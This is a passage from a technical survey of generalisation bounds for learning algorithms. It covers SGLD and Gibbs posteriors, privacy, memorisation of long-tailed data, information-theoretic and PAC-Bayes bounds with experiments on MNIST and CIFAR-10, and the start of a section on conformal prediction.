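The theorem implies a rate of n^(−1/3), so halving the excess error takes eight times as much data. The gap term grows as β² rather than β because the theorem allows unbounded losses, which its proof handles using a log-Sobolev constant that grows with β.

Holding λ* fixed is optimistic. For a loss with two valleys separated by a ridge of height h, λ* shrinks like e^(−βh), so the gap term contains a factor e^(βh). To keep that term small, β can grow no faster than (ln n)/h. The temperature term then falls only as 1/ln n, up to a smaller logarithmic factor, so squaring the number of examples roughly halves it.

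This is a weakness of the proof and not necessarily of SGLD. If the loss lies in [0,1], an exact Gibbs draw satisfies the β/(2n) bound however small λ* is, and the best choice of β again gives √(d/n) up to logarithms. A small λ* only makes the draw harder to compute.

### How small does ε have to be?

For small ε, privacy alone limits the expected gap to about ε/2, so a gap of order 1/√n seems to require ε of order 1/√n, like the 0.074 in the first table. Private language models typically have ε of 2 or more.

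What such a small ε costs is best understood for convex problems. Suppose the loss is convex, its gradients have length at most L, and the d weights lie in a set of radius M. Among private learners, the best possible training error is then of order √d/(εn) above the minimum, ignoring L, M and a factor that depends on δ. If privacy is also the only thing that limits the gap, the learner has to minimise

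ε + √d/(εn),

which gives ε of order d^(1/4)/√n and a sum of the same order. With as many weights as examples, that is n^(−1/4).

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, removed this loss. They showed that the best possible excess error for a private learner is of order

1/√n + √d/(εn),

up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 1 the first term dominates whenever d is smaller than n, so privacy costs almost nothing there. Their algorithm is noisy minibatch SGD that returns the average of all its iterates, and their proof takes the gap from convexity instead of from ε.

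1. After T steps of size η, the training error is at most M²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2 above the minimum, plus a term for the privacy noise that grows with d.
2. If the loss is smooth enough, the coupling argument from the previous section applies, and γ is at most L²ηT/n.
3. More steps lower the first part of the training error and raise γ. Bassily and colleagues take η = M/(L√T) and set T to the smaller of n/8 and ε²n²/(32·d·log(1/δ)).

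With a million examples, 10,000 weights, L = M = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹², the formulas give T ≈ 113,000 and η ≈ 0.003. The training error is then at most 0.0037 above its minimum and γ is at most 0.0003, so the excess true error is at most about 0.004. The privacy guarantee alone would limit the generalisation gap only to 0.46 times the range of the loss.

Neither term in the optimal rate can be improved in general. For the first term, suppose the weight w lies between −1 and 1, each example z is +1 or −1, and the loss is −wz. The best w is then the sign of z's mean. If that mean is +1/√n or −1/√n, n examples are not enough to determine its sign reliably, so every learner sometimes picks the wrong sign and incurs an extra loss of order 1/√n. The second term is the lower bound on the training error of private learners, which Bassily and colleagues transfer to the true error. Setting ε = 1/√n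 turns the second term into √(d/n). In the example, √d/(εn) is 0.0001 at ε = 1 but 0.1 at ε = 0.001.

The argument also relies on the loss being smooth. If a convex loss has kinks, as the hinge loss does, a gradient step can push two runs apart even on an example they share. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) shows that, over T steps of size η, this adds a term of order η√T to the distance between the runs. The stability bound is therefore vacuous for the usual choice of n steps of size 1/√n, and the paper's lower bound shows that a sharper analysis cannot avoid this in high dimension. Using n² steps of size n^(−3/2) restores the 1/√n rate but requires n times as many gradient computations.

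### When the rate is 1/n

Some problems let a learner have low training error and a small gap at the same time, so there is no compromise to make.

In the simplest case, the loss is m-strongly convex with gradients of length at most G, and the generalisation gap of a Gibbs draw is at most 2G²/(mn) at every β. Letting β go to infinity removes the extra training error from sampling at a nonzero temperature and leaves a rate of 1/n. Adding a penalty (λ/2)·|w|² to make a convex loss strongly convex does not achieve this rate. On weights of length at most R, the penalty raises the training error by up to λR²/2, while the gap is at most about 2G²/(λn). The sum of these bounds is smallest at λ = 2G/(R√n), where it equals 2GR/√n, so the rate is again 1/√n.

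In the other common case, the list contains a model with almost no error, and the stability bound is far too loose. Catoni's variant of the PAC-Bayes argument shows this for a Gibbs draw with β = n and a loss ℓ in [0,1].

1. Since e^(−ℓ) ≤ 1 − 0.632·ℓ for ℓ between 0 and 1, a fixed model with true error L satisfies E e^(−n·L_S) ≤ e^(−0.632·n·L), where the average is over data sets.
2. Let f(w) be 0.632·n times the true error of w minus n times its training error. By step 1, the average of e^f over data sets is at most 1 for every fixed model, and so also for a model drawn from the prior.
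3. The inequality behind all PAC-Bayes bounds, E_P f ≤ KL(P ‖ π) + log E_π e^f, now limits 0.632·n times the expected true error by the average of n·E_P L_S + KL(P ‖ π). The Gibbs posterior minimises exactly this quantity, so it is at most n times the lowest training error plus ln K.

Dividing by 0.632·n,

expected true error ≤ 1.58 × lowest true error + 1.58·(ln K)/n.

If some model on the list has no error, the expected true error is at most 0.0011 for n = 10,000 and K = 1,000. The stability bound on the gap for the same draw is 0.5, because it has to hold for every data set and every evaluation loss. The new bound is smaller than the 0.037 in the first table whenever the best model has a true error below about 6%. So the best β depends on how hard the problem is, which the user does not know in advance. It can be as high as n on an easy problem, which gives ε = 2, and of order √n on a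 hard one.

Sampling error is also smaller when the true error is small. The training error of a fixed model with true error p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)/n), which is at most √(p/n). For n = 10,000, the standard deviation is about 0.001 when p = 0.01 and 0.005 when p = 1/2.

### Why rare cases have to be memorised

The compromise reduces accuracy more on data with many rare cases. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, models each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species from different angles. The learner does not know how common each subpopulation is, and it cannot predict the label of one it has not seen.

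A small example illustrates Feldman's argument. Suppose half of all photographs come from 5,000 uncommon kinds, each making up one photograph in 10,000, and the other half come from 50 million outlier kinds, each making up one in 100 million. A training set of 10,000 photographs then contains about 1,840 uncommon kinds that occur exactly once, and about 5,000 outliers, nearly all of which occur once. Memorising an outlier's label barely helps, because that kind will hardly ever come up again. But the uncommon kinds that occur once will make up about 18% of new photographs. The learner cannot tell the two groups apart, so it has to memorise both. If it instead guesses between two equally likely labels for all of these photographs, its true error rises by about 0.09.

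Let τ₁ be the expected frequency of a subpopulation given that it occurs once in the training set. Feldman proves that a learner's expected error exceeds the best achievable error by at least τ₁ times the number of these single examples that it labels wrongly. For n = 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, τ₁ is about 0.47/n and about 17% of examples are the only one from their subpopulation. With ten classes, a learner that does not fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15%. The theorem also covers mislabelled examples, as long as the label in the data is the most likely one.

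Feldman measures memorisation of an example as the probability that the learner labels it correctly after training on it, minus that probability after training without it. Averaged over examples and data sets, this equals the generalisation gap, apart from the small difference between training on n and on n − 1 examples. A nearly optimal learner must memorise on long-tailed data, so its gap is large and no valid bound on it can be small.

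A γ-uniformly stable learner cannot memorise any label by more than γ. Under (ε,δ)-DP, the probability of fitting a label drawn at random from c equally likely ones is at most e^ε/c + δ. With two labels and ε = 0.074 from the first table, this bound is 0.54, barely above the 0.5 from guessing. With ten labels it is 0.27 at ε = 1, and above ε = 2.3 it exceeds 1 and is vacuous. Feldman notes that the limit extends to subpopulations with a few examples each, because changing k labels multiplies ε by k.

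This is consistent with the bound for K models. A list of every way to assign one of two labels to each of N subpopulations has ln K ≈ 0.69·N, so √(2·ln K/n) exceeds 1 once N is above 0.72·n. The 1/√n guarantee compares the learner with the best model on a short list, and on long-tailed data a short list may contain no good model.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether rare cases really are unpredictable from the rest of the data. Feldman cites several pieces of supporting evidence:

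- Papernot and colleagues reported accuracies of 98% on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN with privacy, against 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models without it.
- Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot found that the images a private model gets wrong are mostly outliers or atypical examples.
- Feldman and Zhang removed memorised examples from the training sets of image classifiers, and accuracy fell significantly. They also found many visually similar pairs, one in the training set and one in the test set, where the model gets the test image right only if it has trained on the other.

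Later work both supports and qualifies this argument. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare cases also helps a model handle new combinations of them. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, stresses that models memorise useless and mislabelled tail examples as well as useful ones, and that memorisation alone is not enough to tell them apart. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether the theoretical settings resemble typical data sets. Pretraining on public data should weaken the effect, since a model that already recognises a rare bird need not memorise its label from the private data.

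### Small groups pay more

Limiting memorisation increases error more for groups with fewer or more varied examples. Feldman calculates the increase for ten classes, Zipf frequencies and a learner whose memorisation score for any label is at most 1/2. In this model, label differential privacy with ε ≈ 1.8 increases error by the same amount.

| Subpopulations | Examples | Lowest achievable error | Added error from limited memorisation |
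|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.113 | 0.035 |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 0.107 | 0.031 |

If the first two rows describe two groups in one data set of 60,000 examples, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy to the same privacy guarantee and also starts from a higher error. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found in experiments that private training reduced accuracy most for the less well represented groups. Hooker and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compressed models. Feldman suggests evening out the losses by giving a weaker privacy guarantee to the groups that lose most, if the added risk to their members is justified.

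The bound applies to the average gap over the whole distribution, so a group that makes up a sixth of the data can have six times the average gap without violating it.

### Convex problems where information bounds fail

Feldman's result concerns learners that must have a large generalisation gap. In some convex problems, the learner's gap is small but the information-theoretic bounds cannot prove it.

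*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) constructs a learning problem for ordinary gradient descent. Each example is a string of d fair coin tosses, recorded as zeros and ones, and d grows like n²·2ⁿ. With n = 20 there are about 629 million coordinates, and in about 600 of them all 20 training examples have a zero. The loss penalises the square of a weight only where an example has a one, and another term in the loss pushes weights away from zero. The penalty doesn't apply in the 600 or so all-zero coordinates, so gradient descent moves each of those weights by one step of 0.005, while the others stay much closer to zero.

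Anyone who reads the weights can therefore find the 600 coordinates. An example with a one in any of them was not in the training set, and a fresh example has a zero in all 600 with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. The weights reveal almost perfectly which examples were in the training set, yet the weight vector has a length of only about 0.12 and the generalisation gap is of order 1/√n. Uniform stability proves this rate because it constrains only the loss. The learner that hides its data in the low-order digits of its weights shows the same separation, but here it comes from an ordinary algorithm not designed to hide data.

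A refinement called conditional mutual information (CMI) does not help. It uses the setup of one of the data-dependent SGLD bounds, where a coin toss picks the training example from each of n pairs, and measures how much the model reveals about the tosses when the pairs are known. For a loss in [0,1], the expected gap is at most √(2·CMI/n). CMI is at most n·ln 2, but for this gradient-descent problem it is of order n, so the bound does not shrink with more data. The PAC-Bayes bounds that Haghifam and colleagues examined also fail.

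Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights does not work either. Hiding shifts of 0.005 takes noise of about that size in each of 629 million coordinates. Such a noise vector has a length of about 125, while the permitted weights have a length of at most 1. Noise with a total length of 0.1 would have a standard deviation of 0.000004 per coordinate, which is far too small to hide the shifts. Haghifam and colleagues prove that no noise level works, even one chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution.

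This is not peculiar to gradient descent. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023) shows the same thing for a much simpler problem. Each example z is a vector of d coordinates equal to +1/√d or −1/√d, and the loss is |w − z|², so the task is to estimate the mean. The sample mean has an excess error of at most 1/n in any dimension. But for every learner with a small excess error, there is some distribution for which the learner's output must carry information about S that grows in proportion to d. The proof uses a technique from attacks on private data. An accurate estimate of an unknown mean has to correlate with the sample used to compute it, each such correlation implies some information about the sample, and the information adds up over the coordinates.

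For the noisy sample mean with n = 10,000 and a million coordinates, noise that doubles the excess error from 1/n to 2/n leaves about 0.35 units of information per coordinate, or 350,000 in total. The mutual-information bound is then above 4, even with the constant for a loss in [0,1]. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require reducing the information to 200, and the noise needed for that raises the excess error to 0.25. By comparison, a learner that ignores the data and returns 0 has an excess error of at most 0.11 in Livni's construction.

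The information bounds for SGLD and the Gibbs posterior do not contain the dimension, but Livni points out that keeping them small requires noise that grows with the dimension, which raises the training error. For the mean-estimation problem, the exact equation of Aminian and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it divides the information by β instead of n. At the noise level that doubles the error, β is dn/2 and the two kinds of information add up to about d, so the equation gives the correct gap of 2/n.

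Livni left open whether CMI could do better, and noted that a learner can trivially keep its CMI low by training on only √n of its n examples. Its CMI is then at most order √n, which gives a bound of order n^(−1/4) in any dimension. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024), by Attias and colleagues, constructs convex problems where every accurate learner has a CMI too large for a useful bound and, for some distribution, must memorise a large part of its training set.

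### Compressing the model before measuring its information

*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) shows that a modified CMI bound recovers the 1/√n rate on the constructions of Livni and of Attias and colleagues. The modified bound measures the information in a compressed copy of the model.

1. Multiply the weights by a random matrix, chosen independently of the data, that maps them to far fewer dimensions.
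2. Round the result to a limited set of values, which caps the information it can contain.
3. Map it back to the original space, and require that its expected gap be smaller than the original model's by at most some amount a.

The expected gap of the original model is then at most the CMI bound for the compressed model plus a. This works because the earlier failures depend on a dimension that grows quickly with n, at least like n⁴·log n in the problems of Attias and colleagues, and most of those dimensions hardly affect the gap. For generalised linear problems with non-convex losses, the same method gives a rate of n^(−1/4). Sefidgaran and colleagues also report that earlier lossy-compression work had already handled the example of Haghifam and colleagues, with a bound of order 1/n, and that Wang and Mao had handled it with a stability argument.

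They also argue that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation. For every learner that memorises, they construct one that does not and has comparable generalisation error on every distribution. However, they define generalisation error as the gap between true and training error. A learner that ignores its data has no gap and memorises nothing, so a comparable gap does not by itself guarantee a comparable true error. The result also concerns convex optimisation, and it does not contradict Feldman's lower bound for classifying long-tailed data.

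## How close do the bounds come to the measured error of neural networks?

People usually train neural networks with little or no added noise, which corresponds to a β far above n. Most of the bounds so far are vacuous at such β, although the measured gap is often only a few percentage points. On MNIST at β = n, Harel and colleagues measured a gap of 0.012, while their bound was 0.60. Loose constants are only part of the reason, because a bound that contains only β and n has the same value for every data set, including those that nobody could learn from.

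### The random-label test

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) made randomly labelled data a standard test. The same network is trained in the same way on the same images, but with every label replaced by a random one. A network with many more weights than examples can still reach a training error near zero. No learner can predict the random label of a new image better than chance, so with two classes the true error is 1/2, and the gap between true and training error is close to 1/2.

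A valid bound on the gap must therefore be at least 1/2 for this network on random labels. If the bound's formula does not depend on the labels, the bound is also at least 1/2 on the true labels, however well the network does on them. The Gibbs limit β/(2n) reaches 1/2 at β = n.

Uniform stability has this defect by definition, because γ is a worst case over all data sets, including those with random labels. A learner that fits random labels perfectly has a γ of at least 1/2. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that relabelling the data leaves uniform stability unchanged, and concludes that such stability cannot explain why large networks generalise. The 2016 paper concluded from its experiments that neural networks are not uniformly stable over many passes through the data.

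Short training does not solve the problem. Hardt and colleagues' bounds get tighter with fewer training steps, and *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) remarks that by this logic it would be best not to train at all. Real networks do memorise random labels, which requires seeing each example several times, so an explanation has to cover training of that length.

### A prior chosen with differential privacy

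The test need not rule out PAC-Bayes bounds, because the divergence KL(P ‖ π) between the posterior P and the prior π depends on the data. But this divergence is usually very large for a neural network, since a prior fixed in advance does not favour weights that fit the data. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, let the prior depend on the training set through an ε-differentially private procedure.

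1. Dwork and colleagues had shown that such a procedure's output is nearly independent of its data. Except for an added probability of ρ/2, any event involving both is at most e^k times as likely as it would be with independent data, where k = ε²n/2 + ε√(n·ln(4/ρ)/2).
2. The event of interest is a failure of the PAC-Bayes bound. If it has probability ρ′ for an independent prior, it has probability at most e^k·ρ′ + ρ/2 for the private one.
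3. Choosing ρ′ = e^(−k)·ρ/2 makes the total ρ. The bound contains ln(1/ρ′)/n, so it grows by k/n.

Write kl(p ‖ q) for the KL divergence between two coins with biases p and q. With probability at least 1 − ρ, for every P,

kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ (KL(P ‖ π_S) + ln(4√n/ρ))/n + ε²/2 + ε√(ln(4/ρ)/(2n)),

where π_S is the private prior and both errors are averages over P.

Dziugaite and Roy centre a Gaussian prior on weights drawn from a Gibbs posterior with a small inverse temperature β₁, then train further at a larger β₂. Only the draw at β₁ has to be differentially private. They use 50,000 MNIST images, β₁ = 1,000 and a cross-entropy loss capped at 4, so an exact draw is 0.16-DP. The two privacy terms add up to about 0.014 for ρ = 0.05.

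They could not sample exactly from the Gibbs posterior, so they ran SGLD. Being close to the Gibbs posterior in Wasserstein distance does not make SGLD private, but it is enough here because a small shift in the centre of a Gaussian prior changes the KL divergence only slightly. The theorem requires the SGLD weights to be close to some private draw with high probability. At their settings with β₂ = 30,000, a distance of 1 between the two weight vectors adds at most about 0.022 to the right-hand side above.

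Dziugaite and Roy assume this closeness. They acknowledge that the number of steps needed may grow exponentially with β, and that they cannot measure convergence in practice. They checked only that no test error exceeded its bound, which could also happen because the bounds are loose.

They compared their bound with one by Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor (2013), who used the Gibbs distribution of the unknown true error as the prior. The KL divergence from that prior has an upper bound that depends only on β and n, and for a loss in [0,1] the resulting bound on the gap is about β/(2n). Their MNIST network had three layers, with 600 units in each hidden layer. On random labels it learned nothing for β below 1,000 and overfitted heavily once β exceeded the number of training images, as the bound of Lever and colleagues predicts. On true labels the gap rose for β between 10,000 and a million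 and then fell, while the bound of Lever and colleagues kept growing.

| β₂ | Test error | Bound with private prior | Bound of Lever and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 30,000 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 1 |

Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 0.9. The private-prior bound is still below this at β₂ = 2n, though it is about eleven times the test error. By β₂ = 300,000 it is vacuous as well. On a synthetic problem with 50 training points, the bound also stayed useful at values of β above the point where the network began to fit random labels.

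Much of the looseness comes from estimating the KL divergence, which requires the normalising constant V(S), the prior average of e^(−β·L_S). Rare weights with a low training error dominate this average, and the 100,000 samples that Dziugaite and Roy drew from the prior would almost never include them. The estimate of V(S) is then too small, which makes the estimated KL divergence too large.

### The KL divergence as an area

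Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, instead obtain V(S) from a series of Gibbs posteriors at smaller values of β. For fixed data, V(β) is the normalising constant at inverse temperature β, and T(β) is the mean training error of the Gibbs posterior at β.

1. At β = 0 every weight vector has e^(−β·L_S) = 1, so −ln V(0) = 0.
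2. The derivative of −ln V(β) is the prior average of L_S·e^(−β·L_S), divided by V(β). By the Gibbs formula, that is T(β).
3. Integrating, −ln V(β) is the area under the curve T between 0 and β.
4. The Gibbs formula also gives KL(P_S ‖ π) = −ln V(β) − β·T(β). Subtracting β·T(β) removes the rectangle below the curve's final height, which leaves

KL(P_S ‖ π) = ∫₀^β (T(γ) − T(β)) dγ.

The curve never rises, because its slope is minus the variance of the training error under the Gibbs posterior. In the three-model example from the Gibbs section, T falls from 0.267 at β = 0 to 0.132 at β = 10. Subtracting the area of the rectangle, 1.318, from the area under the curve, 1.772, gives the KL divergence of 0.454 in that section's table.

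Physicists have long known this identity, and Maurer and colleagues found after submitting their paper that Ujváry and colleagues had used parts of it in 2023. Inserted into the PAC-Bayes theorem, it bounds the true error using only training errors at higher temperatures. If a model drawn at β has zero training error and A is the area under the curve, then, except with probability ρ over the data and the draw,

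true error ≤ 2(A + ln(2√n/ρ))/n.

For a model with training error L, A is the area minus βL. With B = (A + ln(2√n/ρ))/n, the bound becomes L + √(2LB) + 2B. The experiments use a sharper bound, found by solving the kl inequality exactly, which equals 1 − e^(−B) when L = 0.

Suppose n = 8,000 and ρ = 0.01, and the mean training error starts at 1/2. It drops abruptly to zero at β = 500 on one data set and at β = 12,000 on another, so the areas under the two error curves are 250 and 6,000. At β = 64,000 both networks have zero training error, but the sharper bound is 0.032 for the first and 0.53 for the second. Maurer and colleagues summarise this by saying that small training errors at high temperature already signal good generalisation at low temperature.

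Random labels necessarily produce a large area A. Any classifier has a true error of 1/2 on them, so if the training error is zero, the theorem can hold only if A is at least about n·ln 2, or 5,500 here.

The identity also sharpens the initial-loss bound of Harel and colleagues. Let λ be the share of the initial divergence KL(π ‖ P_S) that remains after some training time. Following their proof with this factor included gives

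KL(P_t ‖ π) ≤ λ·β·L₀ + (1 − λ)·A.

At the start, λ is 1 and this is their bound. As the run approaches the Gibbs posterior, λ falls to zero and the area A replaces β·L₀. A is never larger than β·L₀, because the curve starts at L₀ and never rises.

### Why the experiments need a calibration

To estimate the area, Maurer and colleagues ran SGLD at β = 0, 500, 1,000, 2,000, doubling up to 64,000, and recorded the average loss once it had stopped falling. They added up the areas of rectangles, with the loss at the left end of each interval as the height. For exact Gibbs draws this overestimates the area, because the average loss falls as β increases.

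SGLD does not draw exactly from the Gibbs posterior, so a rigorous bound has to include the KL divergence between the two. The best available upper bound on that divergence grows with the step size times the number of weights. Maurer and colleagues calculate that even to distinguish β from 2β in their smallest network, which has 392,500 weights, they would need a step size of around 10⁻⁷. This calculation generously sets the curvature and log-Sobolev constants to 1. Their experiments used step sizes of 0.01 and 0.005. The guarantee for a single draw is even harder to obtain, because it needs a KL divergence that is exponentially small in n.

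They therefore adjusted the bound with a heuristic.

1. Train the network on the same images with random labels, and estimate the area Ā in the same way.
2. Find the smallest factor r for which the bound computed from r·Ā is at least 1/2, the known true error, at every β on the grid.
3. Compute the bound for the true labels from r·A.

The method uses only training data. It assumes that SGLD distorts both areas in the same proportion, and Maurer and colleagues sketch an argument for this in Bayesian linear regression at low temperature. It also assumes that the PAC-Bayes bound is tight on random labels. The theorem implies only that the real KL divergence on random labels is at least large enough to bring the bound to 1/2. The calibrated area equals this minimum at the β that determines r. If the real divergence is larger, the calibrated bound for the true labels is too low.

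The numbers below are therefore predictions from training data, not guarantees. They exceeded the test error in every case that Maurer and colleagues tried.

### Results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

The main experiments used 8,000 training images in two classes. The classes were the digits 0–4 and 5–9 for MNIST, and animals and vehicles for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The table gives results at β = 64,000, which is 8n. On random labels, the fully connected networks with two hidden layers reached a training error of about 0.1 or less at this β, and the bound was above 0.5.

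| Data | Network | Test error, plain SGD | Test error, SGLD | Calibrated bound | Factor r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 hidden layers | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.086 | 0.77 |
| MNIST | 3 hidden layers | 0.036 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.26 |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 hidden layers | 0.142 | 0.172 | 0.227 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 hidden layers | 0.142 | 0.178 | 0.281 | 0.24 |
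| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 (convolutional) | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.203 | 0.18 |

The tightest bound depends most on the calibration. For LeNet-5, the factor r shrinks the estimated area about twelvefold. If the training error was zero, the same calculation without r would give about 0.37 instead of 0.038. For the networks with two hidden layers, the correction is smaller, and r barely changed across ten random seeds (0.75 ± 0.02 on MNIST and 0.84 ± 0.02 on CIFAR-10). This shows that r is reproducible, but not that the calibrated bound is valid.

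The calibrated bounds at β = 1,000 rank the networks in the same order as the test errors at β = 64,000. On MNIST, the bounds were 0.177, 0.235 and 0.089 for the three networks in the order of the table. The rankings also agree on CIFAR-10. A run at high temperature, which takes little compute, can therefore help to choose an architecture, whereas choosing β by the bound of Harel and colleagues favoured the least accurate network.

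Maurer and colleagues trained a fully connected network and VGG-16 on 8,000 examples from SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers. They report the same pattern as on the other data sets, with calibration factors of 0.14 and 0.17.

Maurer and colleagues also used the full MNIST data set with all ten classes. The fully connected network had a test error of 0.034 and a bound of 0.247, and the convolutional network had a test error of 0.018 and a bound of 0.203. The bounds are about 7 and 11 times the test errors, much looser than most of the two-class results. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) trained networks of the same two kinds to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound directly. With a prior that did not depend on the data, their best bounds were 0.316 for a fully connected network with a test error of 0.092 and 0.217 for a convolutional one with a test error of 0.051. Maurer and colleagues'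 test errors and bounds are both lower, but the earlier bounds do not depend on a calibration.

### Computing stability for one network and one data set

Another way to use the data is to compute how much a particular training run could change. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) does this with formal verification, which proves properties of a program by tracking every state it could reach.

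1. Their software runs gradient descent with an interval for each weight instead of a single number. The intervals are wide enough to contain every value the weights could reach if up to k training examples were replaced by anything at all.
2. For a test example, the intervals over the weights give an interval for the loss. Its width limits how much the loss could change.
3. Averaging the widths over fresh examples, with a correction for sampling error, limits the average loss change for the data set in hand.

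The expected gap is an average over all data sets, so a stability certificate for one data set does not bound it. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker borrow a device from differential privacy. Let u_k limit the instability of every data set that differs from S in at most k examples, and let U be the largest value of u_k·e^(−bk) over all k, for a chosen number b. Then U can be replaced by a closely related quantity whose logarithm changes by at most b when one example changes, so it is rarely far below its typical value. With probability at least 1 − ρ over S,

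expected gap ≤ U·exp(b√(n·ln(1/ρ)/2) + nb²/8).

With b = 1/√n and ρ = 0.05, the exponential factor is 3.9 for every n. The discount e^(−bk) has fallen only to 1/e by k = √n, so training on 10,000 examples has to stay fairly stable even when about 100 of them change at once.

The method needs no convexity, smoothness or added noise, and it treats the algorithm's random choices as fixed. However, the intervals must stay finite even when all n examples change. On a two-dimensional toy problem, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker found their bounds consistently tighter than earlier bounds with valid proofs, and overall they report improvements of orders of magnitude. One common numerical approximation fell below the real gap, so it was not a bound. Their other tests included a small network on MNIST, and ImageNet classification using ResNet-18 features.

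The intervals widen with each layer and each training step, so the bounds become loose for deep networks and long runs. A tighter certificate may come from a better calculation rather than a more stable network. The averaged version needs fresh examples from D, which could also be used to measure the trained model's error directly.

### Does stability explain why networks generalise?

A bound can be valid and even tight without explaining why a network works. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue that stability cannot explain this, because its definition does not favour one kind of predictor over another.

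A relabelling argument shows why. Given a γ-stable learner for two classes and any fixed rule f that assigns 0 or 1 to each photograph, we can build a second learner that flips the training labels wherever f is 1, trains as before, and flips its predictions back in the same places. Its loss on any example equals the original learner's loss on the relabelled example, so its γ is the same. If f looks random, the second learner does badly on real photographs, because it trains on labels that look random. Both learners have the same guarantee on the gap, but only the original has a low training error. Ebtekar and colleagues prove similar invariance results for standard measures of the complexity of a set of models, and note that the KL divergence in PAC-Bayes bounds does not change if one transforms the prior and the posterior in the same way.

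Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the choice a learner faces with functions on the numbers 0 to 18. Suppose the training data show that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule f(x) = x fits, and so does x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 modulo 19, but the first maps 0 to 0 and the second maps it to 9. Each belongs to a family of 361 functions, so a guarantee based on the size of the family is the same for both. Theory can prevent overfitting by keeping the family small, or underfitting by making it large, but preventing both requires an assumption about the world. Their candidate for this assumption is a preference for rules that a short program can compute, given everything the learner already has access to.

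This criticism does not invalidate the guarantees, since they bound only the generalisation gap. It also does not rule out data-dependent versions of stability, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* considers a possible way forward. According to *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, there is still no theorem that separates the cases where stability is the right explanation for good generalisation from those where the model generalises well but stability cannot be the explanation.

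In the area bound, the area is at most ln(1/p) if the prior puts probability p on weights with zero training error. For random labels in two classes, any fixed network fits all n labels with probability 2^(−n), so p is typically at most about 2^(−n) and ln(1/p) is at least about n·ln 2. The area is small for true labels if random weights fit them far more often than that. This does not explain why random weights fit the labels that occur in practice more often than random ones. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a relevant result by Buzaglo and colleagues, who proved that disproportionately large regions of a wide network's weight space compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute.

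### What exists for language models

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker certified a small classifier that labels tweets as hate speech or not, trained on the internal features of three language models, Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, which have roughly one to two billion weights. The bounds were tighter when they clipped gradients more strongly. The language models were frozen while the classifier was trained, so the certificate limits overfitting to the labelled tweets but does not cover pretraining.

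Private pretraining does make the calculation possible for a whole language model. VaultGemma's γ is at most about 0.05 (see the section on private training), which is too small for the model to have fitted random labels.

Ebtekar and colleagues also cite two 2024 papers by Lotfi and colleagues as evidence that bounds on overfitting can apply to practical networks. One is *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, and the other treats individual tokens as the data points.

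## Can private training replace held-out data when setting prediction sets?

A classifier that returns a single label doesn't show how far to trust it. Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any model and any data distribution, but the standard version requires holding some labelled examples out of training. A sufficiently stable training method might make this unnecessary, because its errors on the training data are a fair guide to its errors on new data.

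### The quantile rule

Conformal prediction needs a score that measures how badly a label fits an input, according to the model. For a classifier, a common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the label. In regression, it is usually the distance between the prediction and the true value. The user chooses a miscoverage level α, such as 0.1, and split conformal prediction then has four steps.

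1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Compute the scores of the remaining m examples, called the calibration set, with their correct labels.
3. Let the threshold be the r-th smallest of these scores, where r is (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most the threshold.

With nine calibration examples and α = 0.2, r is 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest calibration score. The prediction set contains the correct label of a new example exactly when that label's score is among the eight smallest of all ten. The ten examples come from the same distribution and none was used to train the model, so the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, and the coverage is 8/10.

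The argument requires only that the scores be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. A poor model therefore has the same coverage as a good one, but larger prediction sets.

### Reusing the training data breaks exchangeability

Holding out a calibration set leaves fewer examples for training. If we instead train on all n examples and take the threshold from their scores, the threshold comes out too low, because scores are usually lower on examples the model has fitted than on a new one.

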